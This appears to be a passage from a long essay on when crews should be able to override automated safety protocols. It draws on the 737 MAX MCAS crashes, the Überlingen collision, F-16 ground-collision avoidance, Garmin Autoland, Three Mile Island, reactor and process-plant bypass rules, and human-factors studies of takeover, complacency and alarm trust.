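Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 because software on both Boeing 737 MAX aircraft kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts. The two crashes killed 346 people, even though Boeing's approach seemed like it should have protected crews from this kind of conflict with the software.

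The 737 is an older design without the 777's computerised limits. For the MAX, Boeing added a scripted function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) because the new engines changed how the aircraft handled close to a stall. When the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds, and it used angle-of-attack readings from a single sensor.

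The crew had three ways to resist:

- They could pull back on the control column. On earlier 737s, pulling back stopped any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing removed that cut-off for MCAS, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling.
- They could press the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which move the stabiliser. This cancelled MCAS, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot let go.
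- They could cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches between the seats. This ended MCAS for good, but it also disabled the pilots' own electric trim and left them to turn a wheel by hand. Earlier 737s had let the crew switch off the automatic trim alone.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it expected crews to treat any MCAS failure as a "runaway stabiliser", an old fault with a well-known checklist. But a runaway stabiliser keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed, then started again. If a crew undoes 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, each cycle leaves the stabiliser half a degree further nose-down. After five cycles, it has moved as far as it would in one unopposed activation.

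On the Lion Air aircraft, a wrongly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The night before the crash, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault. After MCAS activated several times, they cut the power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. The captain of Flight 610 didn't find that solution. He countered MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter presses did not undo each movement. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off.

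Boeing's safety case relied on pilots reacting to a faulty MCAS activation within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result "catastrophic". The NTSB found that when Boeing tested crews' responses to an MCAS fault, it simulated the stabiliser movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor. Both accident crews also had to deal with a stall warning that shook the control column and with conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. No crew should have been expected to perform under those conditions as it would with a single fault.

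After the first crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reminded crews of the cut-off switches. The Ethiopian crew used them after the second activation. By then the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still at take-off power, and the air loads on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. More than two minutes later the crew apparently switched the electric trim back on and briefly trimmed the nose up. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft hit the ground within half a minute.

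Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the design. The NTSB and its French counterpart agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's handling of engine power. The objection has some merit, since a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand. But even if they are right, the override worked only for a crew that also did several other things correctly within about a minute, during a false stall warning.

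Regulators grounded the MAX from March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 with four relevant changes:

- MCAS compares both sensors, and the software disables it for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilot can't counter it by pulling on the column alone.
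- Pilots learn about it and train for its failure in a simulator.

The third change matters most for final authority because it restored a principle that Boeing had dropped. Pilots can now override the system with their instinctive response alone.

### Überlingen

The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, is the strongest evidence for the opposite view. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were both at 36,000 feet and on a collision course. Each carried TCAS (Traffic Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft and follows fixed rules to issue instructions to climb or descend. Two TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. TCAS does not move the controls, so a crew can override it by flying a different manoeuvre.

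A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, and the 757's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the climb instruction, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

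The controller's order was not unreasonable in itself, since the Tupolev would probably have passed beneath the 757 if the 757 had stayed level. But neither he nor the Tupolev's crew knew that TCAS had told the 757 to descend. The TCAS units on the two aircraft had coordinated their instructions, so this case differs from a disputed leak alarm, where a crew that cancels changes only its own chances. Here, the Tupolev crew's override made the correct response of the 757's DHL pilots fatal, and those pilots had no say in it.

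The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller over TCAS. The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS, the airline's procedures and the manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that some of the material gave the controller priority. The same problem had arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided. There too, one crew obeyed a controller and the other obeyed TCAS, and the pilots avoided disaster only by swerving at the last moment.

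International rules now tell pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Engineers also improved the software so that the units can reverse both aircraft's instructions if one moves the wrong way. The crew keeps final authority over its aircraft, but a controller's conflicting instruction is no longer a good enough reason to override TCAS. This rule is right because the controller's radar picture refreshed much more slowly than TCAS data, and his instruction took seconds to say when little time was left.

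### Ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft goes further than TCAS by taking the controls. It follows a scripted protocol that pulls the aircraft away from the ground when the pilot doesn't. The US Air Force has flown it on the F-16 since 2014.

Flying a sound aircraft into the ground was the main cause of death among F-16 pilots. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such accidents and 24 deaths in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004. Engineers first tried warnings, but according to Air Force Magazine, six different warning systems on the F-16 did not change the accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots could not respond to warnings, and many warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

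Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, which drain blood from the brain. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives the average blackout as 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g and was less than four seconds from the ground when the software took over. Since blackout and recovery take 27 seconds on average, neither a warning nor more training could have enabled the student to pull up in time.

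The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It locates the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation, and compares the predicted path with a profile of the highest ground ahead, taken from an onboard digital map. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. The F-22 has a simpler version that recovers the aircraft when it is about to go below a minimum altitude the pilot has set.

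Tests showed that pilots do not like to come within about 1.5 seconds of the last moment when recovery is possible, so the designers set the system to act later, when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain. An alert pilot will nearly always have pulled up before the system acts.

The wait also gives the system better evidence of whether the pilot needs rescuing. As an invented example, suppose the pilot is unconscious or disoriented in one dive in 10,000, and an alert pilot lets the margin fall below 0.8 seconds only once in a million dives. The chance that the pilot needs rescuing is 0.01% at the start of a dive, but about 99% if the pilot still hasn't pulled up with 0.8 seconds left. This is Inagaki and Sheridan's argument for letting a computer act late, applied to an aircraft.

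#### Do no harm

The designers gave the system three requirements, which Shapiro lists in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose.

The first requirement means that the system must not itself endanger the aircraft or the pilot. FAA VAIL Project, an introduction to the design of such systems, gives the example of a system that inhibits itself when it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because a recovery based on the wrong attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground. Most flights never come near a ground collision, so a fault that can occur on any flight can easily do more damage than the protection prevents. MCAS, which relied on one sensor, did not meet this requirement.

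Non-interference ranks second because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and they will switch off a system that gets in the way. A system that prevents 99% of ground collisions when it is on, but is on for only half of all flying, prevents fewer than one that prevents 80% and stays on. Experience with the six earlier warning systems had shown that this concern was real. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates a version for light aircraft on the same two criteria, protection and nuisance.

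The ranking reduces protection somewhat. A system that acts at the last moment has no margin for an error in its map or its prediction, and one that holds back when its data are doubtful leaves the pilot without help. The designers evidently thought that pilots would accept a system that sometimes failed to act, but would not accept wrong interventions.

#### The 0.3-second override

Test pilots at first wanted an override that was always available, but they changed their minds after the team developing the system in an experimental F-16 gave them one and they flew with it. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog as saying the tests showed that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet if the pilot overrode the autopilot for 0.3 seconds during a hard pull-up. That is plausible, since a jet diving at 45 degrees and 600 miles per hour loses nearly 190 feet in 0.3 seconds,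 and it loses more while the pull-up builds again. The recovery starts less than a second before it is too late, so the aircraft does not have that much altitude to spare.

The team therefore stopped the pilot from rolling or yawing the aircraft during a recovery. The pilot can still pull harder, up to the limit of the wing. The first pilot the system saved did so and reached 7 g instead of 5.

The pilot can also cancel the recovery at any moment by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. Pilots therefore keep final authority but can't interfere by accident. A disoriented pilot may well nudge the stick the wrong way, but is much less likely to press a separate switch. The Nagoya crash, in which a pilot and an autopilot made opposing control inputs, shows why it is safer for one of them to have control at a time than for both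 to share it.

In the F-16 version, a pilot who is conscious but has lost track of which way is up can also start the automatic recovery by hand, as Fabara describes.

#### Aircraft and pilots saved

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s, by the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm gave that figure in December 2026 while announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), and it matches the figure in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. In 2012, the Air Force projected that the system would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's whole remaining life, so it has already saved more people than projected.

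The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three saves in the F-22, but Lockheed Martin credits it with only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the software only sounded an alert, and the disoriented pilot then pulled up manually. Whether that counts as a save depends on what the pilot would have done without the alert, which nobody can know. Including the F-22, the total is therefore 14 to 16 pilots.

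The clearest cases involve unconscious pilots. Two passed out over Nevada in 2020 and regained consciousness during the pull-up. Both helped with the recovery, but Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* quotes the Safety Center's conclusion that their own actions would have come too late. The US Navy will begin installing the system on its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets and EA-18G Growlers, Aviation Week reported in September 2026.

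A tally of saves leaves out needless activations and the collisions that the system failed to prevent. Testing provides part of the missing evidence. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. A rule of thumb is that zero failures in *n* trials puts the true failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here means that fewer than about one pull-up in 560 fails under similar conditions. That is more than reliable enough for a system that acts only when a crash is otherwise almost certain.

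### The first emergency Autoland

Garmin Autoland is a scripted system for small aircraft that takes over when the pilot can't fly. It picks an airport, radios air traffic control, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. Its designers had in mind flights like the golfer Payne Stewart's in 1999, when his Learjet flew on for nearly four hours with both pilots unresponsive and then crashed.

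Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. Both pilots put on their oxygen masks. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that an automatic descent mode and Autoland engaged as designed once the cabin pressure had fallen too far. The system flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely. On the way, it incorrectly announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated.

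The pilots could have cancelled Autoland at any time but chose not to. The Air Current reports that, according to the operator, they left it on "due to the complexity of the specific situation", wanted to keep every available tool in use, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Ryan adds in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the company called this "conservative judgment".

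The pilots had the authority to make this choice, although it was not how the system was meant to be used. The King Air's approved manual restricts Autoland to emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated. The FAA told The Air Current that a partly incapacitated pilot may use it too. The operator relied on the rule that lets a pilot in command depart from any other rule as far as an emergency requires.

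The restriction has a good reason. Garmin argued that the occupants of an aircraft with no working pilot will probably die, so even an imperfect landing system would be a great improvement. Regulators therefore accepted lower reliability than they require of airliners' automatic landing systems. That argument doesn't apply to an aircraft with two working pilots.

The crew's decision depended on how likely both pilots were to pass out, as some invented numbers show. Suppose Autoland crashes on one landing in 1,000 and conscious pilots on one in 10,000. Suppose also that if the pilots cancel Autoland and both pass out before they can restart it, they have a 90% chance of dying. Leaving the system on is then safer if the chance of this happening is above about one in 1,000. A crew breathing from masks they had just put on, at an altitude where lack of oxygen dulls judgement before people notice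 it, could reasonably put the chance higher than that. Once the aircraft was low enough for them to breathe normally, that risk was gone, and on these numbers they should have landed it themselves.

The sharpest criticism came from a reader commenting on Ryan's article. By this reader's reconstruction, Autoland held the aircraft at about 18,000 feet for ten minutes while it crossed the mountains, then took another six minutes to descend to 10,000. The reader argued that a crew flying by hand could have turned west towards lower ground and descended almost at once. The reader accepted that arming the system in case the pilots passed out was defensible, but thought they gave up their role too soon, perhaps because fear and poor training had left them unable to perform it. The criticism of the route is a good one if the reconstruction is right, but the reader was guessing about the pilots' fear,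 because they had not spoken publicly.

The design also made supervision harder. One of the pilots said they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the radio said they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. Autoland also can't abort a landing and try again, and The Air Current found that the manual does not mention this. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, said the company had designed the system to work if the pilots could do nothing, and that it was learning from the event. Pilots expected to step in when something goes wrong need to know what the system can't do, and they shouldn't have to give up its help to change frequency.

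The FAA opened an investigation, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the NTSB was also looking into the event. Neither agency appears to have published findings. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026 and that the King Air landing was still its only recorded emergency activation. Nobody yet knows how Autoland performs in the emergency Garmin built it for.

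## How well crews use an override

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes the work left to people harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks they can't automate. The most important of these is taking over when something has gone wrong. Operators then need more skill than usual, but the automation has deprived them of practice. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, whose automatic systems followed scripted rules, and she offered arguments and observations rather than measurements.

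She was also pessimistic about supervision. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. When a computer decides faster than a person and uses more data, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

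### The crew's time budget

Crews have limited time to cancel a protocol, from the first sign that the system is acting to the last moment when stopping it still helps. In a hypothetical case, a false leak alarm starts a protocol that will irreversibly separate a capsule from its main engine after 20 seconds, so the crew has at most 20 seconds to cancel it.

| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
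| Noticing | The crew hears the alarm and finds the message | 2 |
| Understanding | The crew compares the cabin pressure with a second gauge | 12 |
| Deciding | The commander and pilot agree that the alarm is false | 5 |
| Acting | The pilot lifts a cover and presses two buttons | 3 |
| System response | The software accepts the command and disarms the separation bolts | 2 |
| Total | | 24 |

The crew is allowed to cancel and reaches the correct conclusion, but the capsule separates four seconds before the command takes effect. If crews' times follow a bell curve with an average of 24 seconds and a standard deviation of four seconds, about one crew in six will cancel in time.

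Removing the cover and one of the buttons might save two seconds, but that isn't enough, and it would make an accidental press more likely. Halving the time needed to understand the alarm would help more, raising the success rate to about 69%. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend displays that emphasise changes from the normal state, since people who must respond quickly have to recognise a pattern even more quickly. The designers could also delay the separation to 30 seconds, which would let 93% of crews cancel in time. But if the leak were real, crews would have ten fewer seconds to escape it.

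Experiments with automated cars give some idea of how quickly people can take over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies of drivers taking back control. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Most of these drivers had received a request to take over, so they didn't have to work out whether the car was making a mistake, which takes up half the time in the invented example.

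Nuclear engineers decide which tasks to give people based on how much time is available. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec describes a standard that sets minimum response times for operators. If an accident leaves less time than that, the plant needs an automatic response or a different design. Under similar guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), manual actions after a fire must be both feasible and reliable in the time available.

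Bainbridge reached much the same conclusion. People can shut a process down by hand if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Between these extremes, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought.

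### Letting a wrong protocol run

Even with enough time, people are not especially good at knowing when to overrule a computer. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. In most of the experiments, a computer, often running a learned model, gave advice and a person made the final decision.

On average, the person and computer together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the computer alone when the computer was the better of the two, but 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was better.

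Few of these tasks resembled an emergency on a spacecraft, and the participants usually had little at stake. But the pattern would make sense if knowing when to overrule a computer takes much the same knowledge as doing the task well. It suggests that final authority is most useful to a crew that could have handled the problem itself, and that one that depends on the system's expertise may make things worse by overruling it.

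A crew may fail to stop a harmful automated response because the event surprises them. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, had 20 airline pilots recover from stalls in a moving simulator. The same pilots had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected than when they knew it was coming. Tests in which pilots know what is about to fail are therefore likely to overestimate how well they would respond to a real failure. This is another reason to doubt the four seconds that Boeing allowed for pilots to react on the 737 MAX.

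Lost skill is another cause, though the loss is probably more in thinking through the flight than in flying by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly still sound, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

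This result partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate too, especially the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. Sixteen pilots are too few to settle the matter, and flying a stable airliner may be easier to remember than controlling a chemical process. The experiment does support her view that mental skills decline. She argued that people retain knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results, and that they soon forget what they learn in a classroom if they don't practise it. A crew landing on Mars after months of coasting would have this problem severely, because it could practise only in a simulator.

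Complacency, or checking a system too little because it is usually right, can develop in minutes. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced Complacency* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simplified flying task while a scripted monitor checked for engine faults and missed some of them. Volunteers caught 82% of the missed faults when the monitor's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

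In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch for faults caught nearly all of them. Complacency therefore comes partly from how people divide their attention, not just from laziness. People with several jobs give less attention to the one that seems to be running well, which is reasonable until the system fails. Making the system fail more often on purpose would keep them alert, but Bainbridge warned that they would then stop trusting it.

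A crew can also lose track of the state of the vehicle or plant, even when watching carefully. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a process by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over immediately from an automatic system has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Automation can make this worse by hiding a problem while correcting for it. On China Airlines Flight 006, the Boeing 747 that fell towards the Pacific in 1985, an engine had lost power and the autopilot was countering the uneven thrust. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot reached the limit of the correction it could make. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft was already starting to roll over, and he had little idea of how much the autopilot had been correcting.

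### Stopping a protocol that is right

Crews who hear false alarms learn to distrust true ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so those who heard mostly false alarms ignored most of them.

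That strategy would be disastrous with the hypothetical leak alarm, which is true about 17% of the time. A crew that let a random 17% of aborts run and cancelled the rest would have an expected loss of about 14, compared with 0.83 if nobody could cancel an abort. Astronauts would surely take more care than the students, who had much less to lose. But after five false alarms, it is hard to take the sixth alarm seriously, even if acting on it is still the right choice.

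Some of this distrust is justified. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of marathon runners in hospital, whose resting heart rates can be low enough to set off alarms constantly. A nurse who knows the patient is a runner has good reason to discount the alarm, but a nurse may also silence it merely because of hearing too many alarms that day, which isn't a good reason.

The other main cause of wrong cancellation is misunderstanding the situation. Even an alert, well-intentioned and unhurried crew may then shut off the system that is saving it.

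### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back emergency cooling that had started correctly, and much of the reactor core melted or broke up. The accident began when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling water. A relief valve opened to let some of the water escape, as it should have, but stuck open when the pressure fell. A control panel light went out to show that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed.

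Two minutes into the accident, the scripted protection system detected low pressure and started pumps that forced about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor. Within a few more minutes, the operators had cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

They did so because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. A cushion of steam in the top of this tank keeps the pressure under control, and the operators had learned never to let the tank fill with water. In most leaks the level would have fallen. But this leak was at the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the tank, so the gauge showed plenty of water even though the reactor was losing it.

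The pressure was falling at the same time, which should have made the crew suspect a leak, but the control room made that clue easy to miss. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the crew had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the alarm printer fell more than two hours behind.

The operators had time to correct their mistake by turning the pumps back up. The core stayed covered for more than an hour and a half, and the leak went on for over two hours before anyone closed a backup valve. If the operators had never cut the pumps back, the core would have survived even with the relief valve stuck open.

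In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had also interfered with emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open and the pressuriser level rose. The reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious happened. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, but nobody passed on clear instructions to other plants.

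Two crews with similar training and the same kind of gauge had drawn the same wrong conclusion, so a second opinion in the control room might not have helped. A rising level would have made them cut back the pumps with or without a leak, so their judgement added nothing that the protection system lacked, and *m*/*c* was close to 1. Training could have changed that, but their simulator couldn't reproduce this accident, and their course didn't prepare them for two independent failures at once.

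### Protection that has to finish

Reactor engineers had already written a rule against interrupting protective actions. IEEE 279, a 1971 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, required a protective action to finish once it had started. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1973), which then regulated reactors, told designers to apply this rule to actions that an operator started by hand as well. The later standard, IEEE 603, kept the basic criteria unchanged, according to NRC (1998).

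Designers usually comply by using a "seal-in", a circuit or piece of software that keeps a command active after the signal that triggered it has gone. Without one, cooling pumps started by low pressure might stop and start again as the pressure reading kept crossing the limit. NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells its reviewers to look for seal-ins in a plant's logic diagrams.

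Such a rule probably wouldn't have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. NRC (1999) explains that the 1971 standard covered the equipment that senses a problem and sends the signals to start protection. At Three Mile Island those signals worked and the pumps started. IEEE 603 also allows operators to intervene deliberately. The rule protects well against a flickering signal or an accidental press, but much less well against someone who is sure the pumps should slow down.

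This gap exists because control rods drop into a reactor within seconds, so a shutdown can finish before anyone can interfere, while emergency cooling may run for hours and someone eventually has to decide that the reactor has enough water. A rule that nobody may ever touch the pumps would eventually create its own problems.

In April 1979 the NRC dealt with the problem more directly by telling operators of similar reactors when they could cut back the high-pressure pumps. They could do so only if the low-pressure pumps had been supplying enough water for 20 minutes, or if the water in the reactor's pipes was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. This was better than a lock because operators could still stop the pumps, but they needed evidence that bore directly on whether the core was safe, and a rising pressuriser level was no longer enough. At Three Mile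 Island the water was close to boiling, so the operators would have had to leave the pumps on.

Nuclear rules make it much easier for operators to start a protective action than to stop one. The AEC guide called for manual switches within easy reach in the control room, with as little equipment as possible shared between manual and automatic starts. This design helped at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983. NRC's *Issue 75* reports that the automatic shutdown failed there twice in four days because poor maintenance had left both circuit breakers that release the control rods unable to open on the automatic signal. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times.

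This imbalance suits a reactor, because a needless shutdown mostly costs money, while failing to shut down when necessary may destroy the core. It would suit a spacecraft less well, because a needless abort can itself be dangerous.

All these rules were developed for scripted systems. The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), written for a newer edition of IEEE 603, requires the same inputs always to produce the same outputs. A learned model could meet that condition if nobody changed it after installation, but a language-model agent that can answer the same question differently each time could meet it only if engineers removed the randomness.

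### Bypasses in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have more trouble with inhibits than with cancellations. A technician switches off a shutdown system to test a sensor, then the work takes longer than planned, or the next shift doesn't know the system is off. The main standard for these systems is IEC 61511, which covers the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state. In it, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003) told designers to minimise the need for bypasses while a plant is running, and to keep alarms and manual shutdown working during a bypass. Operators must also know about any bypass.

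A second edition replaced this one in 2016. Together, the standard and the industry's own practice put four obstacles in the way of a bypass:

- A key or password protects the switch. The consultancy Kenexis quotes the 2016 edition, which adds that management controls should back this up.
- Someone has to authorise the bypass, often with a written permit. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from an industry body for chemical safety, advises plants to review a permit that runs for many hours, because conditions may have changed.
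- The bypass has a time limit, as Marszal, in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, explains.
- Another safeguard has to take its place. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the requirement for such measures, and the engineering website Instrumentation Tools adds that the process may keep running only if a hazards analysis has found them adequate.

A hypothetical example shows why the last two matter. Suppose a shutdown system fails to work in one emergency out of 100. If technicians bypass it for eight hours a month, it is unavailable for another 1.1% of the time, which roughly doubles the chance that it won't work when needed. If someone forgets to remove a bypass for a whole month, that adds about 8 percentage points to the average chance of failure for the year. But if a technician stands by a manual valve during each eight-hour bypass and would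 catch nine emergencies in ten, the bypasses add only about 0.1 percentage points.

### When the crew is right

Locks also restrict a crew that is right to override. If the astronauts aboard Challenger in 1985 had needed a permit and a hazards analysis to inhibit further engine shutdowns, the computer could have shut down a second healthy engine before they had both.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument. It criticises specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, for treating variation in what people do as something to remove or control. It argues that this variation is indispensable and that few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. Operators constantly make small adjustments that keep imperfect procedures and equipment working, and a designer who sees only the operators' errors will also prevent these adjustments.

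Three Mile Island is a weak counterexample, because the operators there were following a rule about the pressuriser rather than improvising. Their training had drilled the rule into them, and it was wrong for the situation. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in how plants rely on operators to fill the gaps that written procedures can't cover. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

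The objection to locks is weaker when an override is planned. A process-plant bypass usually is, so the work can wait an hour for a permit, and the lock catches real mistakes. In an emergency that leaves only seconds or minutes to act, a key delays the crew whether its decision is right or wrong, and may prevent it from using the override at all.

A condition based on evidence, like the NRC's 50-degree margin, is more useful because it can distinguish correct overrides from wrong ones. But a faulty thermometer could stop a correct override or allow a wrong one. The crew would then need a way to bypass the condition, perhaps by showing that the reading disagreed with other instruments. That might be practical during a slow coolant leak, but hardly during an engine burn.

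### What astronauts want

The people most likely to depend on these systems want to keep the override. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of NASA's astronauts and analogue astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Anderson sent the survey to 123 people in the summer of 2025; 27 started it and 25 finished. Among those who started, 17 had been on analogue missions and eight had flown in space.

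Nearly all survey respondents wanted human override to be possible at all times, and none preferred fully autonomous AI for making decisions. Across the survey's four situations, which ranged from routine checks to a micrometeorite puncturing the hull, the most popular role for AI was generally an assistant that carries out commands under supervision. Most respondents were uncomfortable with AI making critical decisions without a person. They also wanted very high reliability. In one of the more serious situations, 92% asked for a system that was free of errors at least 99% of the time.

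The sample of 25 people is too small to give precise percentages. Anderson calculates a margin of error of plus or minus 17.6 percentage points when opinion on a question is evenly divided. That figure assumes a random sample, but the participants volunteered, and people with strong views about AI may have been more willing to take a survey about it.

If 24 of the 25 respondents wanted a permanent override, they would be 96% of those who replied but less than 20% of the 123 people Anderson asked. The other 98 didn't reply, so the survey doesn't show what they think. It seems unlikely that most of them want no override at all, given how long NASA has insisted on one, but this inference rests mainly on NASA's history and only a little on the survey.

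Even if every astronaut replied, the answers would be evidence of what crews will accept, not of how well they would use an override. Designers can still use that evidence, because a crew that resents a system may look for ways around it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. But respondents give up nothing by saying they want an override. A harder question would be whether they would go without one for a particular protocol if tests showed that crews wrongly cancelled that protocol more often than they saved themselves by cancelling it.

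The survey also asked about AI in general, so its results don't apply directly to scripted protocols, which astronauts already know and train with. The respondents' demand for 99% reliability is hard to reconcile with their faith in human override. In the 1993 complacency experiment, people watching an automatic monitor with constant reliability missed two-thirds of its failures. Trained astronauts would presumably do better, but nobody has shown that they would come close to 99%.

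Better evidence may come from a study at NASA's Johnson Space Center. According to Anderson, it examines how spaceflight affects a crew's ability to take manual control in a simulated lunar landing, and how changes in balance and thinking contribute to the effect.

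## What the system should explain to the crew

The people in the astronaut survey wanted an override. Anderson reports that they also strongly valued explainability, and that all of them wanted to help develop and train any AI they would later use. Early involvement makes sense because much of what a crew needs to know about an emergency protocol takes too long to read in an emergency.

### Before, during and after an emergency

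Before an emergency, the crew should learn what triggers the protocol, what it will do, how long they will have to cancel it and what it ignores. The Lion Air pilots, whose manual left out MCAS, had to work this out in the air.

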